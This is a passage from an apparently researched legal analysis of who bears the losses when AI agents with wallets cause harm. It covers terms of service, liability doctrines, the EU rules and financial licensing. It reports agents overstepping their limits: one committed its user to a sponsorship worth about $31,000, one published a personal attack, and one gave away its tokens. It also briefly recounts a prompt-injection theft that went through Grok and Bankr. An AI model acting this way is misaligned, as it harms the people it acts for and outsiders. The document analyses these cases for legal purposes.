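When a launchpad is the customer, the developer also knows less about who is using the model. Under a mid-2025 version of its agreement with businesses, OpenAI can use the text that passes through its models to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. That allows it to look for scams in what Dana's agent reads and writes. But its contract is with the launchpad, and Dana is one of the launchpad's "End Users". Unless the launchpad passes on names or account numbers, OpenAI might see twenty agents promoting the same token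 without knowing that one person runs them.

This also limits what OpenAI can do about abuse. It can cut off the launchpad, which would stop thousands of harmless agents along with Dana's, or it can ask the launchpad to find the account responsible. Asking is clearly better in most cases, but it works only if the launchpad keeps good records and wants to help.

The same contracts help explain why launchpads pass losses on to users. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* reports that a business must take disputes with OpenAI to arbitration and can recover no more than it paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months. Both sides also give up claims for indirect losses. A launchpad that paid $2,000 a month could therefore recover at most $24,000, even if a faulty model had emptied wallets holding $500,000. The launchpad or its users would have to bear the rest.

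### What a contract can settle

Terms of service can divide a loss between the companies and people who agreed to them, and they let a platform suspend an account without waiting for a court. They can also encourage companies to take precautions. Wagman cites the card industry's move to chip cards, when whichever party had not adopted chips bore certain losses from counterfeit cards. In principle, a similar rule could make a launchpad pay for thefts that a list of permitted recipients would have prevented.

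But the card networks could impose that rule because banks and merchants both depended on them. No single company has that power over launchpads, model developers, wallet providers and social platforms. Wagman also doubts that these companies will agree by themselves on a fair division of losses, because each would prefer that someone else bear them. The terms so far support that view. Moltbook and Circle make the user solely responsible, and Coinbase makes the other firm solely responsible for its own app.

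A contract also cannot make one party "solely" responsible to outsiders, because it binds only the two parties to it. The person whom Ash falsely accused never agreed to Moltbook's terms, so those terms could not take away that person's right to sue Moltbook, Ash's owner or anyone else. Whether such a lawsuit would succeed depends on liability law.

Platforms can try to recover what they pay out by making users cover their costs, as OpenAI does in its consumer terms. If a court ordered a platform to pay a victim $200,000, the platform could demand that sum from the operator. But it would recover little if the operator were a student with $900 in the bank. In practice, the clause may do more to discourage users from complaining than to shift large losses onto them.

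Companies also cannot use their terms to remove rights that the law gives to consumers. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and a card issuer cannot raise that amount in its terms. In the European Union, an unfair term in a standard contract does not bind the consumer. But the $50 limit does not help someone who authorised an agent to buy and then got the wrong thing. ConductAtlas argues that the rules on fraud losses and disputes are still based on "a world where humans clicked the buy button themselves". ChatGPT Wallet users still click it, but users of Circle's platform may not.

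### Whether novices can accept the risk

There is a reasonable case for making users responsible, since they choose the agent's goal, supply its money and can switch it off. Users who expect to pay for any damage also have a reason to set limits and check the results. *Moltbook and the AI Alignment Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that society can use its existing legal methods once a human is legally responsible for an AI's actions. Without such a rule, someone could run a scam through an agent and then blame the agent.

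The objection is that people who launch agents without technical knowledge can't judge the risk they are accepting. In the terms for its agent wallet, the crypto company Cobo tells users to consider whether the risks, including "additional risks arising either now or in the future", are acceptable given their finances. Even an expert could not weigh risks that do not exist yet. Privy, meanwhile, advertises that Bankr's users don't need to "even think about a wallet". It is hard to defend both positions, because users who don't have to think about a wallet will know very little about what can go wrong with one.

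Another obstacle is that hardly anyone will read all the terms involved in a small purchase. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists at least six documents that seem relevant to someone buying a gift with ChatGPT Wallet: the terms of use, the service terms, the usage policies, the privacy policy, and separate terms and a privacy notice for Wallet. The shop and the card issuer also have their own terms.

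Platforms could reply that people often accept contracts they haven't read, and that drivers are responsible for their cars without understanding engines. This is partly right, since Dana doesn't need to know how a bonding curve works to be responsible for telling an agent to lie about a product. But drivers have to pass a test and, in most places, carry insurance. They also usually aren't held responsible for faults the manufacturer introduced, and Bankr introduced a comparable fault when it rewrote its agent and left out a safeguard.

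The case for holding the user solely responsible is weakest where the platform influences how the agent spends. Suppose Dana's agent wastes $300 hiring other agents on Virtuals' marketplace. Dana may have chosen the goal, but Virtuals set the default that led to the spending and earns fees from it. Wagman raises the same concern about shopping agents. OpenAI took no share of Wallet purchases at launch, but a company that later earned money from merchants would have a conflict of interest that the user could not see. Wagman wants enforceable standards for whose interests an agent serves and for disclosing paid influence.

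A fairer contract would make users responsible for what they chose and could see, and platforms responsible for their own defaults and security failures. OpenAI comes closest by limiting each approval to the purchase on the screen. Launchpads whose agents spend without asking could similarly show users the most an agent can lose and have them confirm that figure before it starts. Dana can decide whether losing $200 would be acceptable even if Dana may never understand prompt injection.

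## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

Liability law determines who pays when an agent harms someone who never agreed to any terms of service. The law treats software as property, not as a legal person, so an agent can't owe money or defend a lawsuit. Liability must therefore fall on a human or a company.

This rule is old and fairly secure. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) reports that US courts have refused to recognise AI systems as inventors, and that Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. The European Parliament once suggested exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission rejected the idea. Critics had warned that companies would use such a person to avoid liability, and that it might own nothing beyond what its creators gave it. An agent with a wallet owns something in a loose sense, but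 victims could not count on being paid from it, since one such agent, Lobstar Wilde, gave its whole token holding to a stranger in one transfer.

The dispute is therefore over which human or company pays. A victim has five main routes.

| Route | What the victim must show | Usual difficulty when an agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A binding agreement, a breach and a loss | The victim may have no contract with the launchpad |
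| Principal and agent | One party acted for another, under its control and with both sides' consent, and did the harm in the course of that work | Software can't consent to anything |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and foreseeable harm that resulted | Courts often reject claims for money alone |
| Product liability | A defective product that caused injury or damage | Software may not count as a product, and lost money may not count as damage |
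| Consumer protection | A misleading or unfair practice that affected consumers | Sometimes only a regulator can sue |

### Contracts that agents make

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly protects contracts made by "electronic agents", provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. So if Dana's agent orders a $60 illustration from another agent, Dana generally owes the $60 even if nobody saw the order.

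The Uniform Act's rule for mistakes mostly protects people who deal with someone else's agent. Someone who accidentally orders ten logos from Dana's agent can cancel if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error, they act promptly, and they haven't benefited from the logos. Dana has no matching right to cancel when Dana's own agent orders ten illustrations.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a crypto exchange led automated programs to trade ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that doing so breached its contract. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited the other's mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the trading program. That test works for a program with fixed rules, but an operator who gives a language model a goal may never have thought about prices.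 A court would then have to examine what someone else knew, or what was known at a different time.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a more ordinary dispute, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay, the organisers threatened a ban, and Heyneman eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

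No court ruled on whether the sponsorship deal was binding. The organisers could have relied on apparent authority, which binds a person to a representative's deal if the person's own conduct led others to reasonably believe the representative was authorised to make it. Letting an agent negotiate by email might be enough. The argument would be weaker if the organisers knew they were dealing with an unsupervised AI.

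### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor as agent

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US case law that courts often follow, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The program can't be an agent in the legal sense, because agency requires the consent of two persons. The company that supplies the program can be an agent, however, which is the theory in *Mobley v. Workday*.

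Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and every one rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers, as *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts. US discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday.

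In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an "employment agency" but allowed the claim that it was an agent of employers to proceed, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Lin reasoned that the software did more than apply employers' criteria by rote, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. If an employer instead used a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not, in her view, be the employer's agent.

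The case is less advanced than reports often suggest. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let older applicants join a collective age discrimination claim. The lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up a much-discussed order of March 2026 as "not much, carry on". In June Lin largely refused to dismiss a new version of the complaint, and Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The court had still not decided whether a vendor is liable, as Fellows (2026) stresses in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*.

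After almost four years, the Workday case has established only that the agent theory is strong enough to litigate, and the parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday opposed nationwide classes that might include millions of people, and asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that employers made all the decisions. It also points out that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

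Chang thinks the theory is sound and would apply it according to how much of the decision the employer delegated. A vendor would be the employer's agent if its software rejects people before anyone at the employer sees them, or if recruiters are free to ignore its recommendations but almost never do. Someone who only publishes an open-source model would not be an agent, because the employer who installs it has delegated nothing to the publisher.

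This distinction fits launchpads well, since Virtuals picks defaults that affect whom an agent pays and hires, which is much more than a spreadsheet maker does. But the law behind the distinction may not fit, because Mobley's claim rests on the word "agent" in discrimination statutes. The case would be directly relevant if a small firm used a launchpad's agent to screen job applicants. No similar statute covers an agent that gives away its owner's savings, so Mobley's success would help such owners only by analogy.

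### Negligence and Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that passengers could claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's staff later said they couldn't (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024).

The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The Canadian law firm Lerners lists the five parts of the finding: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, the airline made it negligently, Moffatt relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of $650.88. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what a chatbot said. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission"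 because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against other pages on the website.

People have since cited *Moffatt* for much more than it decided. It does not bind other courts, and a lawyer quoted by Out-Law News says its effect is confined to its own facts. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* adds that observers were too quick to assume the chatbot ran on AI. The chatbot also only gave information, and Air Canada had put it on its own website for its own customers. A launchpad that rents an agent to a stranger is in a different position. Dana's position is closer to Air Canada's, because Dana's customers deal with Dana's agent.

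In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements that ChatGPT had made to a journalist, who recognised within about an hour and a half that they were false. Chang explains that the journalist chose the question and judged the answer, so OpenAI was not making a decision for anyone. When an agent publishes an accusation by itself, no person has a chance to catch an error first.

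In negligence claims, courts usually ask whether someone could foresee the general kind of harm, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI*. This weakens a defence that developers often have in claims about agents, that nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have put companies on notice. For example, the risk that an unsupervised agent would send far too much money was obvious, even though the crash behind Lobstar Wilde's giveaway was unpredictable.

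The harder obstacle is the economic loss rule. In many US states, a person who has lost only money, without injury or property damage, can't sue for negligence unless they had a special relationship with the defendant, such as client and professional adviser. Most of the harm from agents with wallets is lost money, so a victim would have to argue that running someone's wallet creates such a relationship. That argument seems reasonable for a launchpad's own users, but less so for people who bought a user's token.

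### Defective products

Under strict product liability, a victim must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. US courts have often held that software provides information and so is not a product. Mukherjee and Chang see signs of change in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot companion and a teenager's suicide. In May 2025 a Florida federal judge distinguished what the chatbot said from how the company had designed it, and let a product liability claim proceed on that basis. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested the distinction.

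The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older ones. An older launchpad will probably come under the new directive before long, because an update that substantially changes a product counts as a new release.

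Several of the directive's rules suit AI agents. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The manufacturer stays responsible for defects in updates it controls. A court can presume a likely defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, and can order the company to disclose evidence. Terms of service can't exclude this liability. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which may protect volunteers who contribute to a framework like ElizaOS, but not a company that sells a product built on it.

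The directive covers much less of the harm from launchpads than this suggests, because it compensates victims only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they didn't use professionally. Financial loss alone doesn't qualify. If Ash had wiped the only copy of someone's family emails, the owner could claim, but a person whose agent spent $5,000 on the wrong flights could not. A person whose tokens were stolen would have to persuade a court that the theft had damaged property. The Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims about AI, which might have helped some of these people, but withdrew it in 2025.

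### Misleading customers

US consumer law may be better suited to cases where people lose money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It can also act against practices that cause substantial injury consumers can't reasonably avoid, if the benefits don't outweigh the harm. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, but most states have similar laws that let them.

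A claim against a launchpad would probably focus on advertising that promises simplicity but omits that the terms hold beginners responsible for every transfer. The omission would have to be important, and vague boasts generally aren't grounds for a claim. A company that prominently stated how much an agent could lose would have a good defence.

Regulators have begun to apply these ideas to AI safety. Blycha and colleagues describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and made misleading statements about safety. The case concerns a developer's own testing, but if it succeeds, launchpads may have to be more careful about what they promise.

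Companies also cannot assume that arbitration clauses will keep customers out of court. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to send a dispute over SuperGrok subscriptions to arbitration because the notice of terms on Grok's sign-up page wasn't conspicuous enough. Bankr lets an assistant ask the user to accept the terms in the same message as an emailed code, and a court might be just as sceptical of that.

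### What a launchpad can say in its defence

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, such as a scam that a stranger posts on X. A launchpad has a weaker claim to this protection when its own software helped write the post, because a company loses the protection for content it is responsible for creating "in whole or in part". No appeal court has settled how this applies to text from a language model. A launchpad could argue that the operator's prompt is the real source, which is more convincing if the operator dictated the words than if the operator typed "promote my token".

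Payments are a clearer case because a claim that a launchpad let an agent empty a wallet is not about publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a claim that a speed-recording feature encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously, because the claim concerned Snap's design rather than a user's message. The same reasoning should apply to a claim that a launchpad lacked a spending limit.

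Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal material that a user stores with it if the host doesn't know about the material and acts quickly once it does. This protection is for neutral storage and doesn't cover a user who acts under the host's control. In some consumer cases, it also doesn't cover a marketplace that leads an average customer to think the marketplace itself is the seller. A launchpad that hosts Dana's agent, writes its default instructions and takes a cut of its sales is hard to describe as a neutral host.

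A platform may argue that it only supplies a tool, which is the spreadsheet argument from *Mobley*. This defence works best for frameworks such as ElizaOS, whose developers don't choose the operator's goal, run the agent or earn anything from its payments. It is weaker for Virtuals, which does some of each for agents it hosts. The defence doesn't help if the tool is defective, since people can sue the maker of a faulty ladder without showing that the maker made decisions for them.

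**"The user set the goal."** A user who tells an agent to run a scam is plainly responsible. But most harmful cases involve a lawful goal and a bad method, like Heyneman's request for a speaking slot, and the launchpad's share of responsibility then depends on what it let the agent do. Outsiders may also have rights that the user can't waive. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet browser shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. Perplexity argued that its agent had the customers' permission, but the judge thought Amazon was likely to show that the agent needed Amazon's permission too. An appeals court then put the order on hold. The injunction concerns access to a website rather than an agent's mistakes, but it is one of the few rulings so far on a company that runs purchasing agents for the public.

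California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Yao points out that the law doesn't decide how to divide responsibility between user and developer. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was more at fault.

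### Roles under the EU AI Act and Singapore's framework

The EU AI Act regulates companies before harm occurs and doesn't compensate victims. But it assigns roles that carry duties, and plaintiffs can use a breach of those duties as evidence in a lawsuit. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

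A launchpad that sells agents under its own brand is probably the provider of an AI system, while OpenAI or Anthropic is the provider of the underlying general model. Dana is a deployer if she sells logos as a business. Under the Act, Dana has neither role if she runs the agent as a hobby, and the duties stay with the companies. A deployer can also become a provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system or by adapting an ordinary one for a high-risk purpose. Someone who adapted a general assistant to screen job applicants might become a provider without realising it.

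The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027. Agents that shop, trade or post jokes mostly fall outside these categories, so the delay makes little difference to them. Under the Product Liability Directive, breaching mandatory safety rules can lead a court to presume that a product is defective, but few such rules apply to an ordinary shopping agent.

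Singapore has addressed agents more directly. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's powers before deploying it, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and give users the information and training they need. They should explicitly divide duties among model developers, agent vendors, deployers and users. They should also set checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially an irreversible one, and check whether the approvers are still paying attention.

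Under this approach, several parties have duties at once, whereas Moltbook's clause makes the user solely responsible. The framework creates no right to sue, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful company does. Its main weakness for launchpads is that it assumes an organisation with managers, engineers and a security team. Dana fills all three roles without being qualified for any of them.

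### A design that stops for consent

Two proposals from 2026 aim to help courts apply the older doctrines. Neither is law. Yao's *Reasonable Agent Standard* would judge developers by whether their designs include four safeguards:

- Before any action that is irreversible, financially significant, legally consequential or harmful to outsiders, the agent describes what it plans to do and gets the user's confirmation.
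- When it gives advice, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, it periodically checks that it is still pursuing what the user wanted.
- The developer or deployer keeps records that nobody can secretly alter.

To divide fault, a court would examine the specific step that caused the harm. It would ask whether a person had set an overall goal, whether the agent's recorded sub-goals connect that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. The Davos sponsorship was connected to Heyneman's goal but was never authorised. Yao compares such a user to a client who hires an independent contractor, specifies the result but not the methods, and generally isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs. Liability would instead fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent commit to large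 payments unchecked.

Yao applies the doctrine of "frolic and detour" to agents that replace the user's goal with their own. Under this doctrine, an employer is liable for a delivery driver who takes a slightly longer route, but not for one who abandons the delivery and drives to the seaside. A user would likewise not be liable for an agent that abandoned its task, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

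A real case can involve both kinds of failure. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an OpenClaw-style agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The operator had allowed the agent to write a blog and hadn't read the post. Yao would treat blogging as the authorised task, the attack as a departure from it, and publication without review as a design failure. The operator's share of liability would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given the agent and whether they had ignored warning signs.

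The standard is practical because a judge can check whether a confirmation screen existed without understanding how a language model works. It also suits launchpads such as Virtuals, where the user approves the agent's signer only once. Yao argues that one prompt at setup does little once an agent has been acting for a long time. A user who knowingly chooses an autonomous mode could bear more of the blame, but only if the warning was specific, and that choice wouldn't excuse everything the agent did afterwards. If the records are missing, the court could hold that against whoever was supposed to keep them.

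The comparison with contractors is weaker. A victim who can't recover damages from the client can sue a human contractor but can't sue software. Holding the developer liable instead may be fair, but the old cases don't require it, and it fits awkwardly with the view that a program is just its user's instrument. The standard also needs a threshold for "financially significant", because a $75 virtual card is trivial to some users and a week's food to others. Yao accepts that people may get used to confirmation screens and click through them, and suggests experiments to test this.

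### Tracing fault through the system's operation

Mukherjee and Chang (a different Chang from the author of *Algorithm as Agent*) start from the problem of evidence. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can blame the software because the instruction was lawful, and the developer can blame it because the tool was general-purpose, but the programs that did the copying can't be sued.

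Their answer is to use the software's operation as evidence of what people intended, knew and neglected:

| What a court examines | What it helps to prove | Where the evidence might be |
|---|---|---|
| The goal the system works towards | Intent, or indifference to harm | Reward functions, training data, default instructions |
| What the system could predict | That the harm was foreseeable | Risk scores, warnings and logs |
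| Its safeguards | Whether the company took reasonable care | Filters, approval steps, test results |

If Dana's agent wasted $300 hiring other agents, Virtuals' default instruction to hire specialists would help to show that a choice by Virtuals led to the spending, though not that Virtuals meant any harm.

Mukherjee and Chang assess safeguards with a formula from the US judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that confirming large transfers would cost a launchpad $20,000 a year and would prevent a $150,000 theft that otherwise has a 20% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $30,000 a year, so leaving out the precaution is careless. If the chance is only 10%, the expected loss is $15,000 and leaving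 it out is reasonable. Nobody has good figures for *P* yet, but Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a system's own risk assessments could supply them.

A court would then draw a graph connecting the people, companies and AI systems involved, and use the three kinds of evidence to weigh each link. This could be very useful when several agents hire one another. It is also more demanding than Yao's standard, because somebody has to obtain and interpret internal records from each company, and nobody will do that for a $300 loss.

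Mukherjee and Chang go too far, if taken literally, when they argue that a developer who trains a model on data describing a risk can't claim ignorance of that risk. Large language models are trained on descriptions of nearly every risk people have written about, so on this view almost nothing would be unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang leave the exact limits to the courts. A logged warning about a particular transfer is much better evidence of what a company knew than a crime novel in the training data. But if courts use logs as evidence, companies might log fewer warnings, unless courts also penalise missing records, as Yao proposes.

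### Who might answer for the Grok and Bankr theft

We assume here that US law applies to the theft from Grok's wallet. No court is known to have ruled on the theft, so most of the analysis is legal argument.

| Party | What is fairly settled | What is open to argument |
|---|---|---|
| The thief | Someone who knowingly takes another's property must return it or its value | Whether tricking two programs is also fraud or computer crime |
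| Bankr | It can't blame its software as if that were a separate person | Whether it owed a duty to protect the wallet's owner from a purely financial loss |
| xAI | It can't shift the blame to Grok | Whether it should have foreseen that other software would obey Grok's reply |
| The wallet provider | It must do what its contract with Bankr requires | Whether it owes the wallet's owner anything more when it signs a request that arrives in the normal way |
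| X, as host | Section 230 protects it from most claims over the thief's own post | Whether that protection extends to a reply that Grok wrote |

The civil claim against the thief is the strongest. Criminal charges could be hard to prove, because the thief never broke into an account and the false order came from Grok. In 2025 a US judge threw out a fraud verdict against Avraham Eisenberg, who had drained about $110 million from the crypto exchange Mango Markets, partly because prosecutors hadn't proved he made a false statement to the exchange. The thief's lawyers could argue that their client posted a puzzle and two programs did the rest. Prosecutors could answer that the hidden text was a lie in the ordinary sense, because it was meant to pass as the owner's instruction.

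Bankr is the most exposed of the companies. Its earlier software ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, so it would struggle to argue that the theft was unforeseeable. Restoring the block evidently took little effort, which makes *B* small in Hand's formula. A claimant might not need to prove carelessness, because conversion, the civil wrong of dealing with someone else's property without authority, doesn't depend on fault. Bankr would reply that it never held the keys, and the court would have to decide whether being able to obtain a signature on request amounts to control of the tokens.

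The claim against xAI is weaker because Grok answered a question in public and moved no money itself. If xAI knew that Bankr's software acted on Grok's posts, a court might expect it to have filtered out payment orders. If it didn't know, Bankr created the risk of theft by attaching a wallet to another company's chatbot. Yao's standard leads to a similar result. A transfer of 3 billion tokens clearly needed confirmation, while publishing a decoded message would not have looked consequential to anyone who didn't know about the wallet.

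It is also hard to find a claimant. Bankr's statement about who owned the wallet suggests that xAI would be the claimant, but nobody there is known to have asked for the money back. The DRB holders pursued the thief, but they didn't own the stolen tokens. Their loss was a possible fall in the price of their own tokens, and purely financial losses like that are hard to claim. With roughly $35,000 still missing, a lawsuit would probably have cost more than it recovered.

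## When a launchpad needs a financial licence

A lawsuit over the Grok theft would have come too late to prevent it, but financial licensing rules require licensed firms to identify their customers and watch for suspicious payments before anyone complains. Whether a launchpad has these duties often depends on custody. This test suits banks better than agent launchpads. A bank can move or block a customer's money, so it is well placed to ask who the customer is. A launchpad may never hold the key to Dana's wallet but still run the software that decides when to use it.

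### The US test for money transmission

Under US federal rules, a money transmitter is a business that accepts money, or a substitute for money, and sends it to another person or place. It must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), check its customers' identities and report suspicious transactions worth $2,000 or more. Nearly every state also requires a licence. A business that moves money only as a necessary part of selling something else is exempt, so Dana's logo shop doesn't need to register.

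FinCEN's May 2019 guidance applies this definition to crypto wallets using four criteria: who owns the crypto, where it is stored, whether the owner deals with the blockchain directly, and whether the intermediary has "total independent control" over it. A company that keeps customers' keys and pays on their instructions is a money transmitter. Someone who pays for their own purchases from a wallet on their own phone is not a money transmitter, and neither is the company that wrote the wallet software. A company that only adds a second signature to payments the owner must also sign is exempt too, unless it can move the money alone or keeps the balance in its own accounts.

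This test still applies despite several attempts to change the rules around it. In December 2020 FinCEN proposed that banks and money transmitters keep records of customers' larger transactions with wallets that no company hosts, and report those above $10,000. On 5 October 2026 FinCEN (2026) withdrew that proposal, along with another on services that hide where crypto came from. The House of Representatives passed a version of the Clarity Act, a broad crypto bill, in 2025. That version would protect software developers who cannot independently start transactions with users' assets. In September 2026 the Senate rejected a motion to take up the bill, according to Nam's *This bill could reshape crypto in America* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that the vote was 49 to 50 and that the bill was still pending in late October.

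Congress regulated stablecoin issuers through the GENIUS Act of July 2025, and in April 2026 FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office proposed detailed rules for them on money laundering and sanctions, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). An agent that pays in USDC therefore depends on at least one regulated company, even if its launchpad has no licence. Sanctions law also binds every US company, licensed or not, so a launchpad that knowingly serves a sanctioned customer can't defend itself by saying it holds no keys.

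### Ten services under EU law

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) lists ten services and requires authorisation for each. One is custody, which covers controlling a client's crypto or "the means of access" to it, such as private keys. The others include transferring crypto for clients, passing on their orders, giving personal advice and managing portfolios. A launchpad can provide several of these without holding a key, so custody matters less in Europe than in the United States. According to MiCA's preamble, suppliers of non-custodial wallet software fall outside the rules.

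Firms that were already operating under national law had until 1 July 2026 at the latest to get authorised. A firm needs at least €50,000 in capital to give advice or manage portfolios, and €125,000 to offer custody. It may also need a payments licence, because the European Banking Authority regards some stablecoin transfers for customers as payment services.

Firms authorised in the EU must identify their customers and send the payer's and recipient's details with every crypto transfer, however small. The comparable US rule starts at $3,000. When an agent buys data for half a cent at a time, handling the identity information could easily cost more than the payment is worth. The EU rule doesn't apply when one privately held wallet pays another with no crypto firm in between, which gives developers a reason to avoid regulated firms for these small payments.

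### Three ways to hold the keys

| Design | US federal position | EU position |
|---|---|---|
| The launchpad holds the keys and pays on the user's behalf | Money transmitter | Custody, and probably transfer services |
| A wallet provider and the user must both sign | The provider is exempt if it cannot move the money alone | Depends on whether the provider's share of the key amounts to control |
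| The user alone holds the keys | Neither the user nor the software supplier is a money transmitter | No custody, but advice or order handling may still need authorisation |

A launchpad with the first design has little basis for arguing that it doesn't need a licence. It could delegate the work to a licensed company, as Virtuals and Bankr use specialist wallet providers, but it would then have to show that the other company really has control.

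The middle design, which splits the key between the provider and the owner, is the hardest to classify. Circle's agent wallets use this design, so Circle can't spend alone. That is close to the exempt arrangement in FinCEN's guidance, but the guidance seems to be written for owners who review and sign each payment. If software holds the owner's share and signs whenever an agent requests a payment, the owner may not learn of the payment until a week later.

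State law can also differ from FinCEN on who controls a wallet. California's Digital Financial Assets Law defines control as the power to "execute unilaterally or prevent indefinitely" a transaction. A company whose signature is required can't take the money on its own, but it can block a transaction indefinitely by refusing to sign. On a plain reading, it therefore controls the wallet under California law, though not for FinCEN's purposes.

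An ElizaOS user who keeps a wallet on a laptop is the clearest example of the third design. The framework's developers supply code and never receive the user's funds, so the agents that no outsider can switch off are also the least likely to have a company checking who runs them.

### Deciding what the software signs

Bankr said after the Grok theft that it held no keys, but its software could make the wallet pay without the owner's involvement. That control was independent of the owner, but it may not have been "total independent control", because a wallet provider holding the keys could in principle have refused to sign. No US regulator or court seems to have decided whether an agent platform has such control. In June, Senator Mark Warner (2026) asked the Treasury to bring companies and experts together to clarify the rules for agents in finance.

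*Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, argues that the need for a licence depends on whether the platform keeps "meaningful authority over payment flows", not on how autonomous the agent is. A tool that only carries out payments the user has already authorised, and can't delay or redirect them, is probably just technology. A platform faces closer scrutiny if it holds or shares keys, pools users' money, or can override, pause or redirect payments. By this standard, Bankr looks much more like a financial firm than its statement suggested.

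Agents don't fit well at the harmless end of this range. Dana authorises a goal, such as selling logos, and the model turns it into payments that Dana never considered. If Virtuals' default instructions include hiring other agents, Virtuals has influenced where the money goes, even though it can't redirect a payment once the agent has requested it. Such a payment is only loosely "user-directed", but an instruction that the model might not follow is weak grounds for calling Virtuals a custodian.

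Under US securities law, an investment adviser has custody of a client's money if the adviser can withdraw it by instructing the client's bank, even if the adviser never holds any of it. Permission to buy and sell within the account generally doesn't count as custody. This rule doesn't govern money transmission, but it would be a sensible model for launchpads. Coinbase for Agents lets an agent trade but not withdraw money, except to make small payments for data, while Bankr's agent could send tokens to a stranger's address. Under such a rule, a launchpad that can withdraw users' money would have custody until they cancel its access, even if they can do so at any time, just as an adviser does.

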